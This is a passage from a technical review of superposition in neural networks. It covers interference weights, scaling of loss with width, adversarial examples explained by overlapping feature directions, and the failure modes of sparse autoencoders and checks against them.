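The two definitions can disagree. In the pentagon, a weight of −0.809 connects feature 3 to feature 1. When both features have the value 1, this weight lowers the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 0.19. When features 2 and 3 are active instead, it cancels the false reading of 0.309 that feature 2 would otherwise cause for feature 1. Under the first definition, the whole weight is interference because its ideal value is zero. Under the second, whether it is interference depends on how often each combination occurs.

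Neither definition is practical for a large model. Ten million candidate features have 100 trillion virtual weights between one layer and the next, and the second definition requires testing each weight separately, so researchers need signs of interference that take less computation to check.

The simplest test is weight size, and it works in an easy case. Olah and colleagues trained a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active on 2% of inputs, and the useful weights were clearly positive. They then gave a model a harder task, computing ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix and v a constant. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as useful ones. They had also found that, in a real one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had useful and interfering weights of similar size.

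Another test is to train the model again from a different random start and see whether a weight reappears. In the first toy model, the useful weights agreed between two runs and the interference weights were independent. But the test relies on directions being arranged differently in each run. When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts, the patterns of overlap between class directions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between runs, because classes that look alike ended up with overlapping directions each time. A weight that disappears in a second run is therefore probably interference, but reappearing doesn't rule out interference.

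Olah and colleagues also tested four quick scores: a weight's size, its average effect, its average effect with more emphasis on strongly active targets, and how often it has any effect. The results looked much more promising when the team measured how much of the useful effect on the loss came from the selected weights, rather than how many of the useful weights were selected.

Scores of this kind depend on the data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) discusses a method by Ameisen and colleagues that adjusts virtual weights according to how often two features are active together. The adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and can change with the dataset. Filtering connections by these weights may therefore remove one that matters only on rare inputs.

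A learned filter did better in a replication of the toy model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a method to rank the virtual weights by importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. At its best, the filtered model had a lower loss than the full model, which is direct evidence that some of the removed weights did harm. However, the model had only 128 × 128 virtual weights, and its task was known.

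Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe, or nearly so, to ignore interference weights when the aim is to find out whether a model is aligned, but they are not fully convinced and want others to scrutinise the claim. Interference weights are real connections that affect the output whenever the feature they lead from is active. Leaving them out may give a clearer description of what training selected for, but a prediction of what the network will do on an unusual input has to include them.

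### Loss and width

Language models' loss falls along a regular curve as the models get larger. Liu and colleagues propose that overlap between features explains this. When a single feature is active at value 1, the squared error it causes in another feature's tied reading equals their squared overlap. With many features in m dimensions, the mean squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss.

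A bias and ReLU remove some of the error. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias and ReLU don't change the rate at which the error falls, although the model has not been solved exactly in their work.

The argument was tested on toy models with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. A modified weight decay made the models store every feature by pushing each feature's vector towards length 1. The loss then fell in proportion to 1/m^a, where m is the number of dimensions and a was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different distributions of feature frequency. With ordinary weight decay, the models dropped most features, and the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. Even when all features are stored, a rises above 1 if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α and α exceeds about 1.5. For tokens in real text, α is close to 1.

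For real models, they used four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured the loss on four collections of text. They fitted

loss = C/m^a + a constant

with the same C and a throughout, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, gave 0.88 ± 0.06. An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width reduces the width-dependent loss to 53% of its previous value, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1.

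The match is close, but other mechanisms can produce the same curve. If m units all estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average also falls as 1/m, even if no features overlap. Liu and colleagues mention a model of this kind by Song and colleagues, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than the task requires.

Depth is another problem, because the wider models were also deeper. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, and in these families it grew as about m^2.5, so the number of layers grew roughly as √m. A loss that didn't depend on width, but fell as the inverse square of depth, would therefore also fall as about 1/m. Liu and colleagues say they don't know how the loss depends on depth, and suggest that it may behave similarly to the loss from width.

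The token overlaps in these models add little support, because Liu and colleagues found them too noisy to fit a line, and random directions would give the same 1/m average anyway. A more direct test would be to train models that differ only in width, or to change the overlaps at a fixed width, as Liu and colleagues did in the toy models. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies how sharing dimensions affects a different curve, the loss over the course of training, and uses a linear model.

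### Small changes to the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network err. When features overlap, an attacker has more ways to disturb the network's reading of one feature, because small changes to many others can add up.

The size of this effect follows from the Gram matrix. Suppose an attacker can change the list of feature values by a total length of δ. The largest possible change in a tied reading, before any bias or ReLU, is δ times the length of row i of the Gram matrix. For unit directions, this equals

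δ/√D_i

where D_i is the feature's share of a dimension. In the pentagon, D_i is 2/5, so the attacker can move the reading 1.58 times as far as without overlap. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the factor is about 3.3.

Elhage and colleagues measured this vulnerability in their toy models with attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Ordinary gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where the ReLU outputs zero and its gradient is also zero, so they calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as the models began to share dimensions, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This fits the formula, since the squared error from an attack is proportional to 1/D_i.

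In the reverse experiment, training the models on attacked inputs reduced the sharing, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

### Training against attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated both experiments with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data in which the chance of a feature being active ranged from 1 down to 0.1. With the attacks from the 2022 paper, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With gradient attacks, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. They could not fully explain this dip.

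Models trained on sparser data were also tested on sparser data, so they differed in their test inputs as well as their overlaps. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs for an attack to pass through. They also trained models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs at the same sparsity levels. These models stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In a comparison of two models, the one with ordinary training had about twice the average interference of the one trained on the mixture.

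For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. There was no known way to change the overlap between features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on each version and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for overlap. The more robust versions had lower errors at the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. But robust training may also make a network ignore fine detail, so that its latent vectors vary along fewer dimensions. Such vectors are easier to reconstruct whether or not the feature directions overlap.

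They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on attacked images. In the last group of layers, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase is expected if the attack exploits interference, but it could also be a general response to unfamiliar images. Testing images with random changes of the same size would help rule that out.

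*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) studies this effect in the same toy model. In data with 100 equal features, models trained on attacks dropped more features than ordinary models at each of four sparsity levels. Elimadi then split the features into 30 "robust" features, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" features, with values multiplied by 0.2. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training dropped none when features were active on 10% or 12% of inputs.

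This shows that robust training can reduce sharing by removing features. But the choice of values makes the result almost inevitable. At the sparsest setting, an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19, while the attack has a length of about 0.9. The attack is that large because its length is set at 10% of the average input's length, which comes mostly from the robust features. An attacker could therefore change the input by several times the amount needed to erase a non-robust feature. Elimadi acknowledges that the division between robust and non-robust features is an approximation and that the results can depend on the ratio of the two values.

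Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones the models kept. This is weak evidence that the models dropped them because of interference, since the comparison rescales every direction to length 1. Before rescaling, a dropped feature's direction is shorter than 0.01 and contributes almost nothing to the latent vector.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

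Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted what each attack should look like. In their artificial task, every class has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The network compresses all the inputs into a few dimensions before choosing a class. Because the correct answer depends only on the input totals, they can recalculate it after an attack and check that only the network's answer has changed.

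To push the network from class s to class t, the best change to the inputs of any class i is proportional to

w_i · (w_t − w_s)

If the directions are at right angles, this is zero for every third class. When the directions overlap, the attack also changes inputs unrelated to s or t.

Actual attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random directions. This is less impressive than it sounds. The network is linear, so the prediction is simply the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and the attack method follows gradients. The similarity would be high for any linear network of this kind. Three other experiments provide better evidence that overlap matters:

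- With as many dimensions as classes, the directions were at right angles and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.
- With a fixed number of dimensions, adding classes lowered accuracy under attack.
- When the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to the rest, attacks between other classes left its inputs alone.

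The pattern of overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. With independent inputs, different random starts led to different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. A circular pattern of correlations gave nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps to predict how the attack would change the score of every class other than the true class and the target, and compared these predictions with the actual changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions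 to 0.34 with 100.

Part of this correlation is built into the comparison. To a first approximation, an attack changes a class's score by the inner product of the class direction with the change in the latent vector. The prediction uses the same class directions and assumes that the latent vector moves along w_t − w_s. In two dimensions, a successful attack can do little else but move the latent vector roughly that way. The correlations therefore describe the form of the attacks, but they don't show how many attacks would fail if the class directions did not overlap.

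The effect also appeared without a narrow layer. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But stronger weight decay reduced sharing in the toy models of Liu and colleagues. The results probably differ because those models could drop rare features, while a classifier needs a direction for every class.

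### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Adversarial examples can occur without overlapping features. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that they can arise because networks are largely linear and have many inputs. Suppose a network reads a feature as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by just 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by 1. This would happen even if the network represented only one feature.

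Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers learn patterns that predict the class but are easy to disturb. They attacked images so that a network misread them as another class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the attacks must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack on overlapping features would also contain pieces of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that whether a pattern is fragile may depend on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. The fragile-pattern and overlapping-feature accounts could therefore both be right.

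Other researchers attribute a model's vulnerability to attack to the shape of the boundaries between classes, or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Researchers who study low-rank weight matrices, which compress their inputs into few dimensions, attribute it to directions that the matrices amplify strongly. Stevinson and colleagues reply that two output layers of the same rank can have different overlaps and so require different attacks.

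Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make a weaker claim, which the toy experiments support, that overlap is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary. It is unknown how much overlap contributes in real networks, and Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to speculate.

### Controls for a convincing test

A test of candidate features should compare them with random directions. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A convincing analysis would repeat every step with random directions that match the candidates in number and length, and preferably in variance along each principal component of the latent vectors. Tests that use attacks should likewise compare each attack with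 a random change to the input of the same size.

The comparison should also match features by how often they are active and by their typical values. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, common features had longer directions and smaller overlaps than rare ones. Rare features may also be harder to read simply because the network has seen fewer examples of them. If features with large overlaps are read less accurately, their rarity could therefore explain both. The comparison should also match pairs by how often they are active together, because correlated features can improve each other's readings.

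Even a well-matched correlation doesn't show that overlap causes the errors. That takes an intervention, for example:

1. Choose inputs on which feature i is absent, and find an output that depends on feature i.
2. Add the direction of another feature, j, to the latent vector and measure the change in that output. The inner product with w_i isn't a useful measure here, because it changes by w_i · w_j whatever the network does.
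3. Repeat this with a random direction of the same length, and with feature j's direction after removing its component along w_i.
4. Do the same for other features with larger and smaller overlaps.

If overlap causes the effect, it should grow with the overlap, and removing the shared component should largely eliminate it. If the effect persists after the removal, the network may have a meaningful connection between the two features, or it may read feature i along a direction other than w_i.

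The most direct intervention is to change how much the features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues did this in their artificial task by forcing one class's direction away from the others during training. In a real model, researchers could continue training with a penalty on selected overlaps, then measure reading errors and vulnerability to attack. They would need to compare this model with one given the same extra training without the penalty, and check that both were equally accurate on ordinary inputs.

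## Recovering features whose directions are unknown

Without a list of feature directions, a sparse autoencoder has to find the directions and the values together, from the latent vectors alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, a list of n directions u_1 to u_n, each of length 1. There are usually many more of them than dimensions. Each direction, together with the value that the autoencoder reads for it, is an entry. The encoder calculates the values z_i, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the latent vector:

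z_i = ReLU(v_i · (h − b) + c_i)

ĥ = b + z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2 + ... + z_n u_n

The encoder is therefore a ReLU readout with its own directions v_i. Gradient descent adjusts all the directions and constants to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_n)

The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an absolute-value (L1) penalty, rewards small values and few active entries. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise doubling a direction and halving its value would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also makes readings too low. If one feature is active at value 1 and its direction is exactly right, the loss for a reading z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest readings and sets the rest to zero.

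In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 dictionary entries on eight billion latent vectors. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries closely and found that most of its entries were easier to interpret than neurons. Some entries stopped responding during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match latent vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

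An entry is a direction that helps rebuild latent vectors with low loss. Neither part of the loss refers to the network's features, so showing that an entry is also a feature requires separate evidence.

### Why one pass is weaker than sparse optimisation

For a given dictionary, sparse optimisation searches for the best values separately for each latent vector. An autoencoder instead learns a single rule that can be applied quickly to all of them, which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls amortised inference. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that this rule must sometimes fail even where sparse optimisation can recover every value.

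A ReLU encoder cannot read every feature correctly in a compressed representation if every pair of features can be active together at any positive values. For each pair i and j, the reading for feature i must rise by exactly as much as f_i does and must not change with f_j. The encoder would therefore have to remove all interference with a linear readout, which the section on readouts showed to be impossible in a compressed representation.

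O'Neill and colleagues learned the directions and values together in tests with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. The correlation between the learned and true values was more than 10% higher with sparse optimisation than with an ordinary autoencoder.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder because they were concerned that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a latent vector results from many layers of computation. Their test on GPT-2 small doesn't resolve the disagreement. They had a language model describe each entry in words, then measured how well the description predicted where the entry was active. Entries from an encoder with an extra hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the ordinary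 autoencoder and sparse optimisation. They suspect they trained the sparse optimisation version poorly, and they have no explanation for the larger encoder's high score.

### How two features become one entry

Suppose "mentions a dog" and "mentions a forest" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features have the value 1. The latent vector is w_1 + w_2, which has length √2, or 1.41. An autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

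| Active entries | Values | Penalty, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "forest" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| one merged entry, (w_1 + w_2)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The merged entry has a lower sparsity penalty, so the autoencoder represents a combination as a single feature. If the dictionary also keeps separate entries for "dog" and "forest", inputs with only one of them have the same penalty as before. The merged entry can also lower the penalty when the two features have different values. With "dog" at 0.9 and "forest" at 0.4, the merged entry can represent the 0.4 that they share, with a penalty of 0.57, and the "dog" entry adds the remaining 0.5. The total is 1.07, compared with 1.30 with separate entries alone.

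A merged entry takes a place in the dictionary that could hold another feature, so it is worthwhile only for pairs that often occur together. *Feature Hedging* cites an example by Till, in which an autoencoder learns an entry for "red triangle" alongside "red" and "triangle". An observer could then conclude that the network stores coloured shapes as single items, when it stores colour and shape separately.

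The ambiguity in the fan example gets worse when the directions are unknown. The network in that example did have a "wolf" direction, but an autoencoder can learn a "wolf" feature even when the network has no such direction.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have named three ways in which entries can fail to match features:

| Error | Example | Cause | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Separate entries for words starting with "L" and with "l", but none for both | Room for narrower entries and pressure to use few at once | Two entries together detect the property much better than either alone |
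| Absorption | The entry for "starts with S" is inactive on the word "short" | The sparsity penalty, when one feature implies another | Misses that a linear probe does not make |
| Hedging | An entry for an HTML attribute also contains part of the "stylesheet" direction | Reconstruction error, when the dictionary is too small for correlated features | Old directions change when new entries join the dictionary |

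Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used a spelling task to study the first two because its correct answers are known. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. To find splitting, they trained a classifier on the single best entry for a first letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They counted a rise of more than 0.03 from one extra entry as a split. Adding the second entry clearly raised the score for "L" but hardly changed it for "N". Splits were more common in autoencoders with fewer active entries.

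Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain splitting with a family of features such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has one entry for the family, that entry is mostly "pet" and responds to all pets. With two entries, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no entry responds to pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own entry. Splitting does little harm if users notice it, because they can recombine the entries.

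Absorption is harder to notice. The word "short" always starts with S, so an entry for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction without being wrong. The autoencoder then needs one active entry instead of two, and the penalty again falls from 2 to 1.41. Unlike the merged entry for "dog" and "forest", this needs no extra dictionary entry. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four perpendicular artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. When one occurred only with a more common one, its entry became the sum of the two, and the entry for the common feature no longer responded to inputs containing both.

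They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One entry detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where an entry for that specific word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main entry's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's spelling far more than doing the same to any other entry. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of the entry's direction that lay along the probe's direction before setting the entry to zero.

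Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main entry is completely inactive and one other entry clearly dominates. Because of absorption, an entry that seems to detect a dangerous topic could miss particular words, even if all the examples that activate it most strongly fit the topic.

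Hedging occurs when two features have to share an entry. Suppose feature 1 is active on 25% of inputs, feature 2 is active on 20% of those and never otherwise, and both have the value 1 and perpendicular directions. If a dictionary's only entry matches feature 1 exactly and ignores feature 2, the mean squared error is 0.05 without constants. Tilting the entry towards feature 2, until its component along feature 2 is 0.24 times its component along feature 1, reduces the error to 0.038. *Feature Hedging* trained an autoencoder on this case and found a ratio of about a quarter. A higher penalty did not help, because the tilt doesn't make the entry active more often. When the features tended to exclude each other, the entry's component along feature 2 was negative.

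To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the same paper added 64 entries to trained autoencoders and continued training them alongside unmodified copies. It then measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The movement was much greater in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 entries or fewer, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536. In one case, a new entry represented stylesheets in web pages, and the old entry that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

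Larger dictionaries have less hedging but more absorption, so the remedies for these two errors conflict. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by training a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the latent vector on its own. This makes hedging worse because the innermost dictionaries are small. Giving each inner dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores but did not eliminate either error.

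### When the directions can be identified

Sparsity makes it possible to find the directions. If every feature is active on every input, an observer can replace the directions with mixtures of them, change the values to match, and get the same latent vectors.

The five evenly spread directions in four dimensions from the section on readouts show how sparsity helps. If at most two features are active, every latent vector lies in one of ten planes, one for each pair of features. Because any four of the directions are linearly independent, two planes meet along a feature's direction if they share that feature, and only at zero if they share none. An observer with enough latent vectors to recognise the planes can therefore find the directions from the lines where they meet.

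In general, the argument needs four conditions:

1. The latent vector is the sum of the features' contributions, with little or no residual.
2. At most k features are active at once.
3. Any 2k directions are linearly independent, with some margin if there is noise.
4. The features occur in enough different combinations, with enough different values.

Real data are most likely to violate the fourth. If two features are always active together at the same value, the latent vectors contain only the sum of their directions. If one feature implies another, a subtler ambiguity remains. Let "starts with S" have the value a and the direction w_1, and let "short" have the value b and the direction w_2. For any positive number t,

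a w_1 + b w_2 = (a + t b) w_1 + b (w_2 − t w_1)

Both sides have the same two active features, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either one. Peng and colleagues point out that the data can still show when each feature is active, even though the direction for "short" is undetermined.

The first condition assumes that the features have directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that training on classification gives features directions, provided that every relevant variable matters for the task and the network's representation preserves them all. They also added the latent vectors for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball. The sum was similar to the latent vector for an image showing both. Their statistical test used only ten such examples.

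Even when directions can be identified in principle, training may not find them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the right number of entries and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost no true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

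The test was hard because even sparse optimisation with the true directions would need about 200 dimensions, by the rough threshold of 2k ln(d/k) from the section on readouts. But the success of TopK with equally common features shows that the directions could be found, and that a method can completely fail to find them and still get a similar reconstruction score.

### The theory of atomic features

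In October 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed that language models have a fixed set of "atomic" features, which larger autoencoders gradually uncover. Suppose the latent vectors are exact sums of features from a set of M, with at most K active at once. Their first theorem is that any dictionary with fewer than M entries that reconstructs every latent vector exactly must use at least 2K entries on some input. With 10,000 features and at most five active at once, a dictionary of 9,999 entries would therefore have to use at least ten on some input.

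They compare this to someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and replaces the two words with "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would have to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is two words instead of one. The proof has three steps:

1. Link each true direction to the entries that the rival dictionary uses to reconstruct it.
2. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K entries, every group of true directions has links to at least as many entries as there are directions in the group.
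3. By Hall's theorem, a classical result about matching, each true direction can then be paired with a different entry. The rival therefore has at least M entries.

The proofs were completed with the help of AI and published in computer-checked versions, so the main question is whether their assumptions hold. One assumption is that every combination of K features occurs, with sufficiently varied values. For 10,000 features and K = 5, there are far more combinations than any collection of text contains.

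The theorem also assumes that any 2k directions in the rival dictionary are linearly independent, where k is the largest number of entries used at once. This rules out a dictionary with entries for "dog", "forest" and the two merged, because those three directions lie in one plane. Autoencoder training doesn't enforce this condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out merged entries in a trained autoencoder.

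By a second theorem, a nearly optimal dictionary still recovers the most common features even if it is too small and only approximately accurate, provided that the number of active entries is right and no feature always accompanies another. The dictionary is certain to include a feature that is active more often, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the m most common ones combined, where m is now the number of entries. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this covers on the order of m^(1 − 1/α) features. For α = 2 and 131,072 entries, that is about 360 features if the unknown constant is 1. As α approaches 1, which is roughly its value for tokens in text, the theorem guarantees almost no features. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees. A third theorem extends the result to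 features that imply others, and predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts:

- About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a counterpart in every larger dictionary.
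- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%.
- The best entry for words starting with "a" responded to 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% with 2,048 entries and 95% with 131,072.

These results are good evidence that entries don't simply become narrower as dictionaries grow, but weaker evidence that the entries are atomic. Two directions counted as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. A combination of features that is common in all the training texts could also reappear in every dictionary. The "a" entry may also have returned because the larger autoencoders were allowed more active entries. When the researchers allowed the smaller ones the same number, the dip disappeared. They conclude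 that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active entries. If so, users could reduce it by allowing more. None of the tests used the hidden layers of a model that generates text.

### Near-random directions that score well

Without a list of true features, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores require well-learned directions. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and forced the directions in some of them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The other parts trained normally. These are their summary scores:

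| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a description in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single entry at detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is a loose limit on how far a direction can move from its starting point, because it allows a turn of 37 degrees. A unit vector turned that far has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point. Training can point this component in any perpendicular direction, so the vector can become quite similar to a real feature.

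Completely frozen random directions did worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. But on concept detection, they and a fully trained autoencoder both scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, which has tens of thousands of entries, so some will match a concept by chance.

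Descriptions in words can mislead too. When the encoder was random and frozen, so that chance determined which inputs activated each entry most, about 30% of entries still had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders. A high score on any of these tests doesn't show that the directions are accurate.

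### Checks before relying on an entry

These checks start with the dictionary as a whole and then turn to the individual entries that a user wants to rely on:

1. Train the same autoencoder with frozen directions and with directions kept near their random start. Only the margin over these versions is evidence of learned directions.
2. Train again with different random starts, dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries. Look for counterparts by direction and by the inputs that activate them. An entry that appears only once is a poor candidate for a feature.
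3. Add artificial features with known directions and frequencies to the latent vectors, and retrain. If the autoencoder misses them below a certain frequency, the absence of an entry for a rarer property means little.
4. Compare the entry with a linear probe on labelled examples, including ordinary and weak ones. Where only the probe detects the property, check whether another active entry overlaps the probe's direction, which suggests absorption.
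5. If an entry might be a combination, find inputs with only one of its parts. An entry for two perpendicular features should be about half as active on these, or inactive if the parts have their own entries.
6. Add entries to the dictionary and continue training, alongside an unchanged copy. If the entry's direction moves towards a new one, it was probably a mixture.
7. Calculate the values again by sparse optimisation with the learned directions. A large difference shows that the reading depends on the method, even if the directions are right.
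8. Change the entry's value and measure the effect on the network's output, using the controls from the previous section. As Shi and colleagues note, a network need not use a feature just because it has a good description in words.
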